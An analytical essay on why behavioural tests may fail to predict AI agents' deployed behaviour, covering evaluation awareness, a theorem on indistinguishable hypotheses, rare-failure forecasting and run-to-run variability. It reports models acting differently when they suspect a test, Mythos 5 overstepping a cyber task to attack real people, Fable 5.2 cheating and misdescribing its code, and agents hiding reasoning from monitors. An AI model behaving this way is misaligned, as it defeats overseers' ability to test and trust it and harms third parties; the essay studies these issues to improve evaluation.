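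A failure is much more informative than a pass. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. These failures prove that the model can do this. If the runs were independent, its failure rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%, though the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

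### Tests that leave something out

The $3/n$ bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the tests. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the agent fails at all of them. It could pass every test and still fail ten million times in a billion uses. People who want the agent to misbehave make this worse, because they will look for the tasks the testers missed.

For most software, testers can reduce this problem by collecting more realistic tasks. That helps much less if the software can detect when someone is testing it.

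### One record, many goals

Suppose Ana has ordered tea on each of the last hundred mornings. She may prefer tea, want the cheapest drink, or be trying to please a friend who works for a tea company. All three goals fit her record, but if the café made coffee cheaper than tea, she would switch only if her goal were to buy the cheapest drink.

Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment can establish a theory by eliminating its rivals, because nobody can list all the possible rivals. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Any sequence of acts is consistent with the agent having no preferences at all, since an agent that doesn't care what happens has no reason to act differently.

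Experiments can often narrow down what an agent's goals might be. If the café makes tea the most expensive drink and Ana still orders it, she isn't just looking for the cheapest drink. But Santos-Grueiro points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) that methods for inferring goals usually assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how people collect the data. If Ana knows that the price rise is an experiment and wants to seem indifferent to money, her order no longer shows whether she is.

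### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro turns this into a theorem about tests of alignment. A hypothesis $\theta$ specifies how an agent would behave in every possible interaction. An evaluation regime $E$ is a testing procedure that covers only a finite set of interactions. The agent's next action may depend on the interaction so far and on a signal $z$, which is any information correlated with whether a test is under way. An agent whose behaviour depends on $z$ counts as "evaluation-aware", even if it has no concept of a test.

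Let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability that the tests produce the data $D$ if $\theta$ is true. Two hypotheses about an agent's alignment are *normatively indistinguishable* under $E$ if

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible } D.$$

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses include some on which the agent's behaviour depends on $z$.
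- At least two of the hypotheses agree about every tested interaction and disagree about some others.

It concludes that no test within the regime can distinguish those two hypotheses, however often the tester repeats it.

This limit follows almost immediately from the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional, not universal. The proof doesn't really need the signal. Agarwal's two programs, with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06, ignore whether anyone is testing them and agree on every input outside the gap between those thresholds, so a tester can tell them apart only by trying an input inside it, such as 0.05. But an agent that responds to signs of a test can act one way in the test and another in use on the same input, so trying more inputs won't help while the signs are there.

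In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. A robust agent avoids the lava in both cases. A conditional agent takes a safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed nine times and the conditional agent eight. Someone who saw only the test results would conclude with 95% confidence that the conditional agent's failure rate is below about 0.015%, but in use it was 48%, more than 3,000 times that bound.

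Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced ordinary use. After about 1,500 examples, it labelled every new request correctly when the announcement was worded as in training. When the announcement was reworded, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and usually gave no valid label. The model had learned to respond to particular words and probably had not learned a general concept of being tested.

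The experiment shows that it is easy to train this kind of switch into a real language model. Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that ordinary training doesn't reliably exclude such switches. That seems too strong, because the training data explicitly rewarded the switch. Showing that switches can appear without being rewarded would require evidence from models that developers trained for other purposes.

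### How far tests and use can differ

An agent can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can distinguish them from use. Santos-Grueiro expresses this limit in terms of information, but there is a simpler version. Suppose a situation is equally likely to be a test or real use. Let $q$ be the probability that the best possible guess about which it is, based on everything the agent can observe, is correct. Then the failure rates satisfy

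$$p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}} \le 2q - 1.$$

To see why, suppose someone guesses "use" whenever the agent fails and "test" whenever it doesn't. This guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\, p_{\text{use}} + \tfrac12\,(1 - p_{\text{test}}),$$

which can't be greater than $q$. Rearranging gives the inequality.

If the agent can do no better than chance at telling tests from real use, $q$ is one half and its failure rate can't be higher in use than in tests. This is a good reason to make tests realistic. But even a very slight clue can undermine a guarantee about rare failures. If the agent's best guess is right 50.5% of the time, its failure rate could be a full percentage point higher in use than in tests. That is ten million extra failures in a billion uses, far more than the 300,000 that 10,000 tests without a failure allow. This is a worst case, since an agent that can recognise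 a test may not behave differently in it.

### Models that suspect a test

The best current models often suspect they are being tested. In a pre-release test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

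Suppose, pessimistically, that a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and never fails when it does. Only the other 4% then provide evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Out of 10,000 clean tests, that is 400, so the bound on the failure rate in unsuspecting runs is 3 in 400, or 0.75%. This bound would allow 7.5 million failures in a billion such runs, instead of 300,000. If the model suspected a test every time, even a million clean tests would provide no bound for unsuspecting runs.

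An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic and AISI used different tests, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Mythos Preview's suspicion rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with great autonomy and discovering unethical behaviour, which are the situations where testers most need reliable evidence.

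Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, as a limitation of its safety argument, that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes. It adds that misbehaviour confined to particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Does suspicion change what models do?

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better in AISI's test than it would have in real use. A model may suspect a test and behave as usual, just as a waiter who suspects that a customer is a restaurant critic may give the critic the same service as everyone else. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing it. Developers need models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are in a test, a property that cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.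 In its written principles, Anthropic allows Claude to notice tests and asks it to behave consistently anyway.

The direct way to measure the difference is to change only what the model believes about being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% of runs with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the experiment also bears on AISI's result.

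A fall from 34% to 7% is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and tested one environment and one change to the prompt, which peralice picked from an earlier post as the most telling. The model may also have taken the added sentence as a hint that good behaviour mattered. In some of the runs without the sentence, it may have suspected a test anyway, so it could cheat more than 34% of the time when it suspects nothing.

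The same model cheated in about 10% of runs across a wider set of traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The model might be more honest than Opus 5.5, or just better at recognising traps. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because the model also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. Some of its cheating was also easy to miss. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged several runs because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest, but the numbers in its code differed slightly from the ones it had described.

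Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who gave models further training on texts about how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can raise a model's safety score. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

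Suspicion can also accompany worse behaviour. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through the software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were only simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Believing that its targets were simulated therefore cannot fully explain what it did.

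Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can hurt them. Awareness of testing also doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, because a model might do things in a test that it would never do if it believed the consequences were real.

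Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being evaluated. Either would explain the good behaviour, so more of it in similar tests would not settle the disagreement.

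### Evidence from inside the model

A tester who sees only behaviour lacks information, and extra computing time doesn't provide it. Pérez-Acle contrasts this with a gatekeeper who can read a program's code and so has all the information, but may still be unable to work out what the program will do. One way to give the tester more information is to record what happens inside the agent as well as what it does. Santos-Grueiro notes that two agents may take the same action after different internal computations, and a record of those computations could distinguish them.

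This could become more important if models stop writing that they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that awareness of testing is likely to become harder to detect as models become more capable.

Anthropic has used internal evidence of this kind on Mythos 5.2. As cheema describes the method, an investigator reviews each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal states. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of testing. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

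This goes further than counting how often a model mentions a test, because it can detect unspoken suspicion and link it to an action. But the link doesn't show how the suspicion affected the action. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or it might have refused anyway and only phrased the refusal differently. In cheema's view, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. To find out, researchers could suppress the internal state and run the same test again, though they would need to have identified the right state and changed nothing else.

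Internal readings also come from a finite set of runs. Suppose an agent has a rule that applies only when a message contains a rare phrase. If no test includes the phrase, the rule may leave no visible trace in the recorded internal states. In a short program, someone could find the rule by reading the code, and might even prove what the program does on every input. Nobody can yet read a large neural network that completely. Internal evidence can therefore eliminate some explanations that behaviour leaves open, but it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave on untested inputs.

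### A predictable car that passed its tests

An agent can defeat a test in this way without being unpredictable. It only has to respond to context, which a fully deterministic machine can do. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. One clue was the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

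An engineer who had the code could have predicted what the car would do in either situation. Like the lamp that does the opposite of any prediction it is shown, the software needed neither free will nor randomness. Yet repeating the laboratory tests any number of times would have given the same misleading result, because the clues would have been the same each time. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Developers can similarly examine what an AI agent does in real use, but by then its failures may already have harmed someone.

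## How well can the behaviour of current AI agents be predicted?

Developers have little hope of predicting an AI agent's every step, because two runs of the same agent on the same task often differ. They can predict much more accurately how often an agent will succeed or misbehave, although their forecasts of rare failures can still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Why two runs differ

Most current agents are built around a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how small differences between runs grow. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called a decoder usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The agent's software reads the finished text as an action, such as a search or a refund, carries it out, and adds the result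 to what the model reads next. One different token can therefore change an action and everything after it. Given the same customer complaint, an agent might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another, and pass the case to a human in a third.

The random draws are the easiest part to control, since the same seed gives the same draws. Developers can also set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the decoder always take the most probable token.

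Even then, the runs may differ because of rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. In a real system, the order of such additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. This has more chances to happen in longer outputs, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites earlier work which found that longer outputs vary more.

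Other differences come from outside the model. A web page changes, a database takes too long to answer, or a customer phrases a request in an unexpected way. Someone with a copy of the agent can replay a run only if they also have everything the agent read during it.

### One deviation in a hundred steps

Suppose an observer predicts an agent's path through a task of 100 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the agent does something else. If these chances are independent, the probability that the whole prediction is right is

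$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

For a task of 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

The final result may be much easier to predict. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the agent always succeeds if it stays on the predicted path. If it leaves the path, it finds another way to fix the bug 95% of the time. Its overall chance of success is then

$$0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.95 \approx 0.97.$$

If the agent could never recover from a deviation, its chance of success would be 37%. The result of a long task is therefore predictable only if the agent rarely deviates or usually corrects itself.

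Real agents are less dependable than the one in this example. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and an agent that had solved a task once often failed on another attempt.

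A single accuracy score doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. The newer models were better at estimating their own chance of having succeeded, which gives users some warning of failures.

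### Predicting success on new tasks

A benchmark score of 80% does not show which questions a model will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address this by rating questions and models on the same 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. A language model rates each question's demand on each scale from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a question demands level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and weak logical reasoning is a likely reason.

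The study covered 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A simple statistical method learned from the ratings to predict which questions each model would answer correctly. The researchers compared it with a language model they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, and with a cruder method based on the words in them. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question a model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

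| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Trained language model | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| Words in the question | 81% | 74% | 48% |

The ratings helped most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where prediction was hardest. Even there, predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average.

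The method worked less well for the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, whose score fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the study had too few questions hard enough for such models. The study also included few tasks that require a long series of actions. We can also know that an agent will probably fail without knowing whether it will stop harmlessly or cause damage, such as by deleting backups.

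### Forecasting rare failures

An agent that passes 10,000 tests could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a one in a million chance of answering it. The researchers can often calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for a harmful answer.

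They then look at how the riskiest requests get worse as the number of requests grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving each time requests become ten times rarer, one request in 10,000 will have at least a $10^{-2}$ chance, or 1%, and one in 100,000 will have at least a 10% chance. A developer who tried 1,000 requests would probably have seen no failures, but should expect some soon after release.

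Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of risk on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

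A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast can still warn a developer of a failure before it happens. Like other tests, it depends on requests after release resembling those in the test and on the model responding to them in the same way.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests more representative by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last answer, and have the new model write a replacement. AI graders then count how often the new answers contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same graders count how often each kind occurs in real use.

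The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and replaying conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, predicted the direction correctly in only seven.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that it would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The forecasts were closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, but it cannot predict that a new model will be worse.

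The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

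Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots, because their actions change files and databases, and it is risky to let an untested agent change real ones. OpenAI has tried using another AI model to imitate the tools. When this model had access to resources including the original files and records of earlier tool responses, a judge shown one real and one simulated run misidentified the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

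Agents that work on long tasks can still surprise their developers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for such tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

### Are more capable models less predictable?

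Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

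Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually giving each model the same question at least 30 times. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

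*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measure has an odd consequence. On multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 50 | 5 |
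| Questions it usually gets right | 50 | 95 |
| Slips on each of those, in ten tries | 4 | 1 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 200 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 700 | 145 |
| Error-incoherence | 29% | 66% |

The larger model changes its answer less than half as often as the smaller one, so it is easier to predict. Its errors still count as more than twice as incoherent, because it does not make most of the smaller model's consistent mistakes.

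Graham and colleagues measured the same kind of data in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. In each of three model families, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures when answering the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the study switches between its technical definition of "incoherence" and the word's ordinary meaning. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied in the discussion of the critique that the team had revised its blog post to make the difference clear. He still thinks the result is relevant to safety, because a model whose bad behaviour varies from run to run is less likely to pursue a harmful goal persistently.

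The criticism of the measure seems right, but the two studies are compatible. As models improve, their answers to a fixed set of questions become easier to predict, and a larger share of their remaining mistakes are occasional slips. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces these slips. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time. This method does not work for actions that take effect the first time, such as sending an email.

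More capable models may also be less consistent when a task can be done in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. If so, it is harder to predict how a stronger agent will do a task, even if its success is more certain.

Some variation in models' answers reflects the question more than the model. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so its earlier choices may not have expressed any preference. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 clear questions that have either high stakes or an obviously good answer, and asked each one 20 times. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the same position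 all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models that researchers had trained on narrow bad habits, such as writing insecure code, were much less consistent, and one of them gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

However, a consistent agent can still be unsafe. An agent that reliably pursued a harmful goal would be easy to predict but worse than one that occasionally botched a task.

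### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Researchers also forecast how capable larger models will be by extending a trend from smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues explain that a language model's average error in predicting text falls in a regular way as the model grows. The error is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is a constant. So if making a model ten times larger cuts the error by 15%, making it a hundred times larger should cut the error by about 28%.

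In the discussion of RobertM's critique, Sohl-Dickstein said that such trends often hold from toy systems to intelligent models. But a larger model isn't necessarily much more capable. When Zhou and colleagues compared the two largest models in each of two families, the larger one scored only slightly higher on their ability scales.

These forecasts cover what AI systems can do, not what a particular agent will do. An agent that can find flaws in software could have the same benchmark score whether it uses that ability to repair a company's systems or to break into them. But underestimating capability makes forecasts of behaviour worse, because developers may not test for actions they think the agent can't yet perform.

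### Rules or judgement

Developers can make some of an agent's behaviour easier to predict by giving it rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that clear rules are more predictable than judgement applied to each situation, and that violations of them are easier to identify. Anthropic's announcement of the document adds that rules can work badly in situations that nobody anticipated. The company therefore keeps strict rules for a few high-stakes actions that Claude should never take, and otherwise explains its reasons and relies more on judgement.

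Suppose a customer asks a company's agent to delete all their records. If the agent has a rule never to delete records without a manager's approval, anyone who knows the rule can predict that a well-trained agent will ask a manager. An agent that relies on judgement might ask, delete all the records at once, or delete all except those the company needs for its taxes. Someone who understands what the agent cares about may still predict its choice, much as List's friends predict what he will drink. This requires knowing more than a rule, and it works only if the agent has the values its developers intended.

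If a model follows strict rules, people can predict that it will stop at a forbidden step even if they don't know which route it will try first. It will also sometimes leave useful work unfinished because a rule is badly written. Strict rules are worth that drawback when a mistake could destroy a company's only copy of its records, but probably not when the worst result is an awkward sentence in a draft.
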